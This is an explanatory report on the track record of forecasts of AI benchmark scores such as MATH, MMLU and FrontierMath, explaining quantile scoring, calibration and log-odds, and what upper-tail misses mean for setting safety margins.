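# Do forecasters underestimate AI benchmark progress? The record and its meaning for safety margins

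## What a benchmark forecast states and how it is scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The state of the art on a benchmark is the highest accepted score any system has reached by a given date. Since 2021, forecasting platforms, expert panels and surveys have asked people to predict that score months or years ahead, sometimes for prize money, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with the results. The comparison matters because developers and governments have to prepare safeguards before a capability arrives, based on what they expect. If they habitually expect too little, they will be underprepared.

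Three benchmarks come up repeatedly in this record. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each with a final answer that a program can check. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI, has a few hundred mostly unpublished problems that take a specialist hours or days. Language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH in early 2021, and the first scores on FrontierMath were about 2%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of its model, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

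### The question and its rules

Forecasters predict the number that a referee will announce on a set day, because a prediction about "how good AI will be at mathematics" can't be scored. That number depends on the referee's rules. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley and a co-author of MATH and MMLU, commissioned the first large set of these forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) defines the outcome as the highest accuracy credibly claimed for any machine-learning system on or before 30 June of each year. The rules excluded systems that had been trained on the test questions. On MATH they also excluded calculators, because a short script that tries a thousand candidate answers can solve many competition problems.

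Rules like these can change the answer by ten points or more. The accepted MATH score for June 2023 was 69.6%. The paper that reported it also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but that result did not count because the method's developers had used training data that the rules forbade. After the closing date, another paper reported 84.3% for a model that could run code. A commenter under Steinhardt's post asked why that should not count, since the question's wording on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, did not seem to rule it out.

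FrontierMath, by contrast, lets the system under test run Python as it works, within a limit on the length of the whole attempt, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts predicted the best FrontierMath score by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) tied the question to the problems as of April 2025, excluded the hardest tier, and promised to seek tests on the original problems if Epoch AI changed them.

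In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and dropped five more, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports higher scores across the board on the new version. The 87% that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored on that version is therefore not quite the quantity people were forecasting a year earlier.

The date of the forecast matters as much as the date of the outcome. The Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) closed with a community forecast of 95%, and the result was 94.8%. This close match is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because forecasting stayed open until the day of resolution (the ruling on what the outcome was), when forecasters could look the answer up.

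### Quantiles, and where an outcome lands

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author wrote problems for FrontierMath, recalls that people at the launch expected the benchmark to be safe for years and machines to score no higher than 5%. Within months, machines scored 10% to 25%. The expectation was wrong, but we can't tell how wrong because it came without a date or a probability. Someone who thought it 60% likely made a much smaller mistake than someone who thought it 99% likely.

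A quantile, or percentile, is the value below which a forecaster puts a stated share of the probability. The median is the 50th percentile, with even odds on either side, and the outcome should exceed the 95th percentile one time in twenty. Murphy and colleagues usually ask for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A handful of quantiles gives only part of the forecaster's distribution, which *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) calls a "partial disclosure".

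A real example is Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). At one point, its fifteen forecasters had a combined median of 65.7%, with quartiles at 52% and 78.5%. The best score for 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, so the forecasters overestimated progress. But outcomes should fall below the lower quartile a quarter of the time, so one such result is only weak evidence.

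Murphy and colleagues score quantile answers with a lopsided penalty. For a quantile at level *a*, an answer *q* and an outcome *y*, the penalty is

*a* × (*y* − *q*) if the outcome lands above the answer, and (1 − *a*) × (*q* − *y*) if it lands below.

At the 75th percentile, the penalty is 7.5 for an answer ten points too low and 2.5 for an answer ten points too high. At the 25th percentile the penalties swap, and at the median both are 5. This weighting gives forecasters their lowest expected penalty when they report their true quantile. Raising *q* by one point reduces the penalty by *a* if the outcome lands above *q* and increases it by 1 − *a* if the outcome lands below, so the expected penalty falls until the forecaster's probability of an outcome below *q* is exactly *a*.

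Suppose a forecaster gives these quantiles for next year's best score on some benchmark: 22% (5th percentile), 32% (25th), 40% (50th), 49% (75th), 58% (90th) and 64% (95th). The best score turns out to be 52%. That is a third of the way from 49% to 58%, so linear interpolation puts it a third of the way from the 75th percentile to the 90th, at about the 80th. The score was higher than the forecaster thought likely, but not remarkably so. An outcome of 70% would have been an upper-tail miss, a result above the stated 95th percentile. Statisticians call the outcome's percentile the probability integral transform, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) bases its definitions on it. Steinhardt reports his 2022 forecasts this way, with the June 2023 MATH result at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th.

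We can learn little about a forecaster from one percentile. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often things happen, so over many questions the percentiles should spread evenly, with a tenth of the outcomes in each tenth of the range. Coverage is a cruder check that measures the share of outcomes inside the stated intervals. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) calculates it for weather forecasts by counting. Nine in ten ranges like the invented forecaster's 22% to 64% should contain the outcome. Coverage doesn't show the direction of the misses, so two forecasters can both reach 80% even if one's misses are all above the interval and the other's are split between above and below.

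Calibration is hard to judge from a small number of questions. On twenty independent questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have one upper-tail miss on average, but will have three or more about one time in thirteen. Benchmark questions are also not fully independent, because a single new model can raise several scores in the same month.

### Why the upper quantile matters for safety

A safety margin is the gap between the capability that safeguards can handle and the capability that people expect. The median forecast is of limited help in setting one, because safeguards built for the median outcome will prove too weak half the time, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. For safeguards built for the 95th percentile, that falls to one time in twenty. The right quantile depends on how much harm comes from being early or late, and it lies above the median wherever being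 late is more harmful. All of this assumes that outcomes fall below each stated quantile as often as the forecast implies. In her part of the review *Forecasting* (2020), the statistician Thordis Thorarinsdottir calls calibration a necessary condition for the best use of forecasts in decisions about risk.

### Too low or too narrow

An upper-tail miss can come from a location error or a spread error. In a location error, the whole distribution is too low (or too high). In a spread error, the intervals are too narrow (or too wide), wherever the centre is. The table shows the invented forecast with a correction for each error, applied after an outcome of 70%.

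| Forecast | 5th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 90th | 95th | Where 70% lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 22% | 32% | 40% | 49% | 58% | 64% | above the 95th |
| Everything raised by 15 points | 37% | 47% | 55% | 64% | 73% | 79% | about the 85th |
| Distances from the median doubled | 4% | 24% | 40% | 58% | 76% | 88% | about the 85th |

Shifting the forecast and widening it account for the miss equally well, but the resulting forecasts are very different. After the shift, the forecaster thinks a score below 37% is very unlikely, while after the widening even 24% is quite possible. The 95th percentile, which the safety planner wants, is 79% after the shift and 88% after the widening.

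Only a longer record can separate the two faults. If the forecasts are too low, outcomes cluster in the top percentiles and the bottom ones stay empty. If the intervals are too narrow, outcomes cluster at both ends. Gneiting and Ranjan measure the second pattern by the variance of the percentiles, written as numbers from 0 to 1. An even spread has a variance of 1/12, and a larger value means that the forecasts are too narrow. The variance can mislead on its own. If every outcome lands at the 97th percentile, the variance is zero, which by that definition means the forecasts are too wide, although the actual problem is that they are all too low. The average percentile shows this problem, because it should be near 0.5 and is 0.97 here.

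Applying the wrong correction makes forecasts worse. Widening the intervals of someone who is consistently low puts probability on poor scores that never occur, while shifting up the intervals of someone who is merely overconfident replaces misses at the top with misses at the bottom. Both faults plausibly occur in benchmark forecasting. Steinhardt thinks that most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be, which is an error of spread. In a comment on the same post, a participant in two of the contests suspected that displaying the current score next to the question anchors uninformed forecasters downwards, which would be an error of location.

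### Comparing gains at different heights

A gain of two percentage points means different things at different heights. Going from 50% to 52% is a minor improvement; going from 2% to 4% doubles the number of problems solved. The log-odds scale puts such gains on a common footing by rewriting a score *p*, as a fraction between 0 and 1, as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The log-odds of a 2% score are ln(0.02/0.98), or −3.89, and those of a 4% score are −3.18, a rise of 0.71. Adding the same amount to the log-odds of a 10% score, −2.20, gives −1.48, which converts back to about 18.5%. On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is the same step as going from 10% to about 18.5%, 50% to 67%, or 96% to 98%. Each step roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem. Going from 50% to 52% raises the log-odds by only 0.08.

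Log-odds also make forecast errors comparable. The 2021 contest's median forecast for MATH in mid-2022 was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%, so the forecast underestimated progress by 1.94 in log-odds. The Metaculus median for FrontierMath was 65.7% and the result was 40.7%, an overestimate of 1.03.

The scale has problems at both ends. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so one should first convert a raw score to its share of the distance from 25% to 100%. The 43.9% that the largest GPT-3 model scored in 2020 then becomes about 25%. Very low scores are also noisy. On a set of 295 problems, 2% is six problems, so getting three more right by luck can look like a large improvement. At the top, faulty questions can put 100% out of reach. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so even a faultless mathematician would probably have lost marks on the first version.

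### Reading a panel of forecasters

The spread of answers in a survey shows how much the respondents disagree, but readers easily mistake it for the range in which the outcome will probably fall. Murphy and colleagues plot the spread of their experts' medians and warn that "these series are not confidence intervals". If every member of a panel extrapolated the same chart and arrived at a median of 40%, the medians would have no spread, even if each member thought anything from 15% to 75% was possible.

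A pooled distribution averages the experts' whole distributions and is meant to reflect both each person's own doubt and the disagreement between people. Its variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. Suppose three experts have means of 30%, 40% and 50%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average variance is 100, the variance of the means is about 67, and the pooled standard deviation is the square root of 167, or about 13 points. Across the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to personal doubt and 51% to disagreement.

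One of those questions was about the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%. The typical expert's own middle range, based on the median answers for the 25th and 75th percentiles, was 9% to 28%. The pooled range was 7.3% to 34.6%. Only the pooled range combines disagreement among experts with each expert's own uncertainty, though all three look alike on a chart.

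Pooling forecasts does not guarantee a well-calibrated range. Gneiting and Ranjan show that pooling tends to widen distributions, which helps if the individual forecasts were too narrow but makes the pooled range too wide if they were not. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, warns that a diverse panel can end up underconfident for this reason. In a worked example with three forecasters, *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) reports an average pooled variance of 4.16, compared with an average squared error of 2.83. Pooling also does not correct a bias that all the forecasters share, so if every forecast is too low, the pooled forecast is too low as well.

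Safety planners need the tails of a forecast, which are its least reliable part. Murphy and colleagues asked experts for nothing beyond the 75th percentile. To get a full distribution for a percentage score, they fitted a beta distribution to each person's three answers, and caution that the results may be less reliable in the tails. No expert stated a 95th percentile, so one taken from the pooled forecasts depends a good deal on the shape of the fitted curve. Steinhardt's contest, which opened in August 2021, collected full distributions, including the tails, although one participant recalled that the platform limited how wide forecasters could make them.

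## The 2021 contest: competition maths scores far above the forecasts

Steinhardt's research group held its contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The contest opened in August 2021 and took entries until the end of September. It covered MATH, MMLU and two vision benchmarks. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short video clips. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how often a system still classifies small pictures correctly after an attacker has altered them slightly to fool it, a property researchers call robustness. For each benchmark, participants had to predict the best score achieved by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

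The prizes were small. Each benchmark had a pool of $5,000 across all four dates, and between 60 and 70 people took part, so winnings averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark. The earliest date, 2022, paid the least. Including two extra questions about computing power, the contest offered $3,000 for that year, or roughly $8 per person for each question, compared with $12,000 for 2025. Hypermind combined the participants' distributions for each date into a crowd forecast. Platforms of this kind typically pay by a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest answers.

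*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) reproduces the rules for deciding the outcomes. A score counted if a paper or an AI company's official channel reported it by the closing date, even if the company never released the model. Steinhardt ruled on any ambiguous cases for MATH.

### The results for June 2022

On three of the four benchmarks, the best system scored higher than the crowd's median forecast. The last column of the table gives the error in log-odds, adjusted for random guessing on MMLU.

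| Benchmark | Crowd's median | Result | Result minus forecast, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +0.56 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +0.12 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −0.18 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the upper tails of the crowd's forecasts. The two vision results were some way from the centre, but still within the range the crowd had considered plausible.

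Steinhardt found the shortfall on adversarial CIFAR-10 somewhat worrying, because it suggested that AI systems were gaining capabilities quickly and safety properties slowly. A 3.8-point shortfall on one benchmark is weak evidence for this, and in log-odds it was less than a tenth of the MATH error. The result does show that these forecasters didn't underestimate progress on every benchmark.

The forecasts missed by less on MMLU than on MATH, but the MMLU miss is harder to attribute to a single surprise because it happened in two steps. Gopher, a general-purpose language model from DeepMind, scored 60.0% in December 2021, about ten weeks after the contest stopped taking entries. That score already beat the crowd's median forecast for June 2022. DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, reached 67.5% in March 2022. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, which reused the contest's question for later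 years, describes that result as "significantly outside forecasters' prediction intervals".

### How Minerva reached 50.3%

The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google language model. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* that they made it by further training PaLM, Google's existing general-purpose model, on 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) write in *Minerva*, Google's announcement of the model, that the usual software for cleaning web text often removes the symbols that give a formula its meaning, so the team cleaned its pages in a way that kept the notation.

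The model saw four worked examples and then wrote out a step-by-step solution to each new problem, without a calculator. The researchers had the largest model write 64 solutions to every problem, with some randomness in each, and submitted the most common final answer. This helps because wrong solutions tend to end in different answers. If 20 of the 64 solutions reach the correct answer and the other 44 are spread over dozens of wrong ones, the correct answer is still the most common.

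The table shows the MATH scores for three sizes of model. The smaller two had 256 attempts per problem in the vote.

| Parameters | PaLM | After the maths training | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, the maths training added about 25 points and the vote another 17. Size mattered less than one might expect. The middle model came within seven points of the largest, which was almost nine times as big. Even the smallest model, with a single attempt at each problem, beat the crowd's median forecast of 12.7%.

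Some factors inflated the score, and others probably lowered it. Minerva sometimes reached a correct answer by faulty reasoning, but Dyer and Gur-Ari put the rate of such cases on MATH at under 8% for the middle model, too low to explain the gap between the score and the forecast. About half of the mistakes they examined were calculation errors, so the ban on calculators probably held the score down. The largest model was also trained on only 26 billion tokens of the new data, less than one full pass.

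None of this needed a new kind of model, although Dyer and Gur-Ari note that many people had expected mathematical reasoning to require major advances in model design, external tools, or perhaps a completely different approach. The forecasters of 2021 could hardly have guessed the method, because Minerva drew on PaLM and on papers about step-by-step prompting and majority voting, all of which came out in 2022.

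They could have known how little anyone had tried, though. A commenter under Steinhardt's review of the results pointed out that the only MATH scores available in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two older OpenAI models, without either technique. The commenter argued that with so short a record, forecasters should have used a wide distribution, with more than a 5% chance of a score as high as 80%. The commenter admitted that this was hindsight, but forecasters could have looked up a precedent at the time. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The rise on MATH was similar, from 6.9% to 50.3% in about sixteen months.

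### The closing day

Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for the contest. Steinhardt says this was pure coincidence. If Google had announced it a day later, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

The crowd also underestimated progress in its forecasts for later dates, so the 2022 miss was more than bad luck. In 2021 its median forecasts for MATH were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. If Google had waited until 1 July to release Minerva, there would have been no miss for 2022. But Minerva would have beaten the 2023 and 2024 forecasts on the first day of the new period, and it would have been within two points of the forecast for 2025.

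The published record also understated what existing models could do. Lewkowycz and colleagues gave the same test to davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available language model, and it scored 19.1%, which would have beaten the crowd's median forecast for June 2022. The official figure was still 6.9% on 29 June because nobody had published a better score on the full test.

### Prizes, software and skill

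Steinhardt considered whether problems with the contest explained the misses. The prizes were small, Hypermind's software limited how wide some distributions could be, and the participants may not have been good enough forecasters.

Eight dollars a question is too little to pay for much research. The fixed prize pool also gave forecasters a reason not to share their reasoning, since helping a rival could cost them money. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part and published his reasoning anyway, complained about this at the time.

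But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its good record and interest in AI. Samotsvety used a different program, which accepted distributions of any shape. Its forecast for the 2026 MATH score put 50.3%, the score Google announced in 2022, at about the 75th percentile. The group therefore thought the odds were about three to one that the 2026 score would be lower than Google's.

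Samotsvety gave no forecast for 2022, so we don't know exactly how much the result surprised the group. Since a record score can't go down, the group's probability of passing 50.3% by June 2022 could be at most a quarter to be consistent with its longer-range forecast. It was presumably much lower, because there were four fewer years for progress. This is only one forecast from one group, but it is hard to blame the error on low pay or bad software.

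The forecasting software's limits are a better excuse for the MMLU forecasts than for the MATH ones. Before any results were in, Lifland complained that the limits varied between questions for no obvious reason and made his forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been. On MATH for 2022, however, he hadn't reached the limit. He later said he would probably have given high scores more weight if the software had let him combine several curves, as Metaculus does, but he was 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. For MMLU, he thought there was a 40% chance that better software would have brought the result inside his 90% interval, and perhaps inside the crowd's.

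Some arithmetic supports him on MATH. If a forecaster keeps the median at 12.7% and widens an ordinary bell curve until 50.3% is at the 95th percentile, the standard deviation has to be about 23 points, and 29% of the probability falls on impossible scores below zero. A sensible forecast that allowed for Minerva would have needed a long tail on the upper side only, or a higher centre, and a limit on width doesn't prevent anyone from choosing a higher centre.

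Steinhardt came to think that Hypermind's forecasters were either not especially good at AI questions or not trying very hard. One participant, commenting under *AI forecasting two years in*, also thought they were less informed than forecasters elsewhere. Hypermind's forecasters missed on MMLU again in 2023, when the Metaculus crowd did not.

Yet the stronger forecasters did no better on MATH in 2021. Steinhardt described Lifland as a superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, though Lifland was wary of the title. Lifland expected slower progress than the crowd on all four benchmarks. He particularly doubted the crowd's forecast of 52% on MATH in 2025 because the problems seemed so hard, and he later called his own MATH forecast for 2022 "quite poor". Better forecasters might well have avoided the MMLU miss, but there is little sign that they would have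 avoided the one on MATH.

### What machine-learning researchers expected

In his review of the 2022 results, Steinhardt argued that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the crowd. He based this mainly on his own reaction to the forecasts. He was surprised to see more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have gone that high. He calculated that the crowd's trend was consistent with about 80% by 2028, which he said "still just seems wild to me". He believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, so he inferred that they would have been further off. When his group first released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

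Steinhardt acknowledged that this evidence was informal. No researchers had registered predictions that he could check, and he invited them to do so for the following year. A year later he had largely changed his mind, after AI experts did better than generalists in a formal tournament. *AI forecasting two years in* explains that his earlier impression came from hallway conversations. People probably take more care over a number when they have to write it down and money depends on it. The experts who agree to make formal forecasts may also be better at it than those who don't.

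### The forecasts for 2024 and 2025

The crowd's remaining MATH forecasts from 2021 had medians of 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The accepted score for June 2023 was already 69.6%, so both were certain to be too low long before their closing dates.

OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95% on MATH in September 2024, and Barnett's Metaculus question, whose rules also excluded calculators, resolved at 94.8% at the end of that year. The outcome for June 2025 was therefore at least 94.8%. The crowd's range for that date was about 40% to 60%, though the limits on width may have made it narrower than the forecasters wanted. A parallel Metaculus question with the same closing dates, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), had still not been officially resolved in October 2025, but no ruling could bring the result near 60%.

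In log-odds, the crowd's median for 2025 was too low by at least 2.82. The error was already 1.94 in June 2022, so roughly two-thirds of it arose in the nine months after the contest stopped taking entries. The crowd was less wrong about the pace of progress after that. Adding the log-odds growth it expected over the next three years to the correct 2022 score of 50.3% gives a 2025 forecast of 88%, which is still too low but much closer than the crowd's original 52%. In July 2022, after seeing Minerva's score, the Metaculus crowd also gave a median of 88% for 2025, according to *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*.

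## The 2022 and 2023 forecasts: some forecasters corrected, others missed again

By July 2022, anyone forecasting MATH knew that the record had just jumped to 50.3% and that the crowd in 2021 had expected 12.7%. Steinhardt now published his own forecasts of the MATH and MMLU scores for 30 June 2023, along with his reasoning. Crowds on Metaculus and Hypermind forecast the same two scores within about four weeks of him, so comparing the forecasts can show who had learned from the previous year's miss.

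### How Steinhardt arrived at his numbers

The forecasts came from a one-hour meeting of Steinhardt's research group. Members listed considerations, looked up facts, wrote first estimates and revised them after discussion. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* describes several ways of forecasting the MATH score, two of which led to the same number.

Steinhardt estimated the June 2023 MATH score in two ways. First, he extended the trend. At the pace of the previous sixteen months, the score would have reached 85%, but progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first big jump, so he guessed that MATH would advance at 60% of its old pace and reach 71%. He also listed the improvements someone could make to Minerva and estimated how much each would add. He expected a gain of 21 points if Google or another large organisation tried, which also gave 71%.

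He also allowed for the chance that nobody would try. Six leading language models had appeared since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such releases arrive at random, the probability of a year without one is about 18%. Papers devoted to mathematics were even rarer. Taking both into account, he gave a 12% chance of no significant progress.

His first forecast had a median of 71%. After seeing that the Metaculus crowd's median was 74%, he raised his to 73%, with a 10th percentile of 55% and a 90th percentile of 90%. The change made his forecast slightly worse. The result was 69.6%, which by interpolation falls at about the 47th percentile of his first forecast and the 41st percentile of the one he registered.

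For MMLU he relied more on the trend, because more people had worked on that benchmark and progress had been steadier. He also noticed that two existing models were good at different parts of the test. Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5%, but on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, out of 57 in total, it scored 54.9% while Minerva scored 75.0%. A model as good as the better of the two in each area would gain 20.1 × 19/57, or 6.7 points, and reach 74.2% without any new idea. He then added a year of ordinary progress, allowed for the chance that there would be none, and arrived at a median of 82%, with quartiles of 77% and 89%. OpenAI's GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, at the 66th percentile of his forecast.

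### Two good forecasts and one bad one

The errors in the table are in log-odds, calculated as for the 2022 results.

| Forecaster | MATH median | Error | MMLU median | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | −0.17 | 82% | +0.35 |
| Metaculus crowd | 74% | −0.22 | about 82% | about +0.3 |
| Hypermind crowd | 64.1% | +0.25 | 72.5% | +0.96 |
| Result | 69.6% | | 86.4% | |

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt judges the Metaculus crowd slightly better than himself, because it expected a little more progress and his larger error was underestimating progress on MMLU. He ranks Hypermind last, also behind the two groups in a separate tournament that had asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023. But all three forecasts for MATH were good, and he considers Hypermind's arguably the best because its distribution was narrower and still contained the result.

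On MMLU, the result was far outside Hypermind's distribution. The miss was larger in log-odds than the previous year's 0.56, and it is harder to excuse. Hypermind's forecasters expected the record to rise by five points in almost a year, though it had risen 7.5 points between December 2021 and March 2022. Steinhardt had also written in a July post that their median looked too low, given what a combination of Chinchilla and Minerva could do. They had four weeks to read the post before their question closed on 14 August. A commenter under the post later noted that Flan-PaLM, a Google model published that October, had scored 75.2%, which put the record above Hypermind's median more than eight months before the forecast's target date.

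One participant wondered whether the crowd forecast still included entries from 2021 that nobody had updated. Many forecasters had clearly updated their MATH forecasts, since the median had risen from 21% to 64.1%. They may have put less effort into updating their MMLU forecasts, because the 2022 surprise had been smaller there.

The same participant did not answer the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result "many months before the public", which means outsiders were forecasting a number that a few people already knew.

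### Where the gain on MATH came from

Steinhardt also checked his list of possible improvements against what had happened, because a forecaster can get the total right for the wrong reasons. The new record came from OpenAI, where Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*) trained GPT-4 further on mathematical text and then on correct solutions that the model had written itself, with one step per line. The model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a majority vote over the answers scored 69.6%.

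They did better by replacing the vote with a second model, which estimated the probability that every step of a solution was correct. Choosing the solution with the highest estimate raised the score to 78.2%. To train this second model, people had labelled 800,000 individual steps, including steps in solutions to 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems. Lightman and colleagues therefore tested only on the other 500, but the 78.2% still did not count under the ban on training with test problems.

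Steinhardt both refereed this question and forecast it, an arrangement he had called "perhaps a bit sketchy". The ruling hardly affected his own grade, since 78.2% would have been at about the 64th percentile of his forecast. It helped Hypermind, whose median would otherwise have been 14 points too low.

The table compares his estimates from July 2022 with his later attribution of the gain, in percentage points.

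| Source of improvement | Estimate in 2022 | Attribution in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better method than the majority vote | 8, possibly 25 | 0 (about 10, but ineligible) |
| More mathematical training data | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A better balance of model size and training data | 4, but unlikely to happen | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
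| More general training data to go with the larger model | not listed | 2 |

The attributions add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual rise of 19.3. Steinhardt had identified most of the sources, but his total was close partly because larger gains elsewhere made up for the item he expected most from, which contributed nothing that counted toward the total. He had also not considered that a new model might be worse than Minerva in some respect. OpenAI used 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion, although it filtered them more strictly.

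The right-hand column is also guesswork. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data. Steinhardt inferred the 8 points for reasoning from another team's experiment, in which similar training raised a model's score on primary-school maths problems from 74% to 82%. The agreement between the columns is therefore weak evidence that he understood the causes. The list was still useful in July 2022, because it showed how many known improvements nobody had yet applied. Even if several failed, the score would rise by more than ten points.

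Timing mattered again. Minerva held the record until OpenAI's paper appeared in May 2023, about a month before the closing date. If OpenAI had published in July, the outcome would have been 50.3%, below Steinhardt's 10th percentile, and every MATH forecast in the first table would have looked much too optimistic.

### Dating the Metaculus quartiles

Metaculus displays quartiles of 70.7%, 76.3% and 79.5% for the June 2023 MATH score. These are almost certainly not the crowd's July 2022 forecast, which had an upper quartile of 83%. The outcome of 69.6% fell below the displayed lower quartile, but it therefore may not mean that the crowd overcorrected after Minerva.

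The matching question about MMLU helps date the figures. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* shows quartiles of 85.6%, 86.6% and 87.9%, which span only 2.3 points and centre almost exactly on GPT-4's 86.4%. In July 2022 Steinhardt's quartiles were twelve points apart, and he found his forecast very similar to the crowd's. Nobody could have been so precise before OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, so these must be late forecasts, probably the last before the question closed. The MATH quartiles very probably date from June 2023 too.

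By then, Lightman and colleagues had published both scores. The crowd's median of 76.3% was between the two, closer to the ineligible 78.2%, so some forecasters may have expected that score to count. Others may have expected another paper before the end of the month. Either way, the late quartiles are weak evidence of how well the crowd can forecast a year ahead. The outcome was also only 1.1 points below the lower quartile, or five or six of the test's 500 problems.

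The crowd's earlier forecasts are more informative, and there are medians for all three remaining dates of the original contest.

| Date | Median in July 2022 | Last displayed quartiles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 74% | 70.7%, 76.3%, 79.5% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 83% | 88.5%, 91.1%, 92.9% | at most 94.8% |
| June 2025 | 88% | 93.6%, 96.8%, 98.9% | at least 94.8% |

The bounds for 2024 and 2025 come from Barnett's question, which resolved at 94.8% for the end of 2024. In July 2022 the crowd expected slightly too much progress over one year and too little over three. Its median for 2025 was too low by at least 0.91 in log-odds. The 2021 contest's error for the same date was much larger, at least 2.82, though the Metaculus crowd already knew about Minerva. Even starting from the correct score of 50.3%, the Metaculus crowd expected at most about two-thirds of the log-odds growth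 that followed.

By August 2023, the crowd's median forecast for 2024 had risen from 83% to 88.9% on MATH and from 88% to 90.2% on MMLU. The MATH forecast rose even though the accepted score for 2023 had just come in below the crowd's expectation. Forecasters could see the ineligible score of 78.2%, and anyone willing to keep the test problems out of the training data could use the method behind it.

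### A larger sample of questions

Two benchmarks are too few to establish a general bias. A larger set of forecasts comes from a Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned in 2019. Of its 111 questions about AI, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Forecasting closed between about four months and two years before each outcome. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found where each outcome fell in the crowd's final forecast distribution.

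Across all 69 questions, outcomes were spread evenly over the percentiles of the crowd's forecasts, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as share prices, though this could be chance. Of the 32 benchmark outcomes, 15 fell above the crowd's upper quartile, compared with the eight expected if the forecasts were well calibrated. Of the 17 paper counts, 15 fell below the crowd's median.

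Prieto found a statistically significant difference between benchmarks and the other categories, although the difference from economic measures was less clear. The tests probably overstate the evidence, because the 32 benchmark questions covered only 13 separate measures, most of them at three dates, and a single new paper could affect several answers.

Many of the benchmark misses were small, and the forecasts were very narrow. On COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, the crowd's quartiles for June 2021 were 57.3 and 57.6, barely above the existing record, and the result was 58.7. Forecasters seem to have assumed that no better system would appear within four months. This looks like a spread error, but because a record can't fall, a forecast bunched tightly around the current record can be badly wrong only by being too low. The crowd sometimes expected too much progress. On WikiSQL,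 which tests whether a system can turn questions into database queries, its median for February 2023 was 91.6%, but the record stayed at 87.8%.

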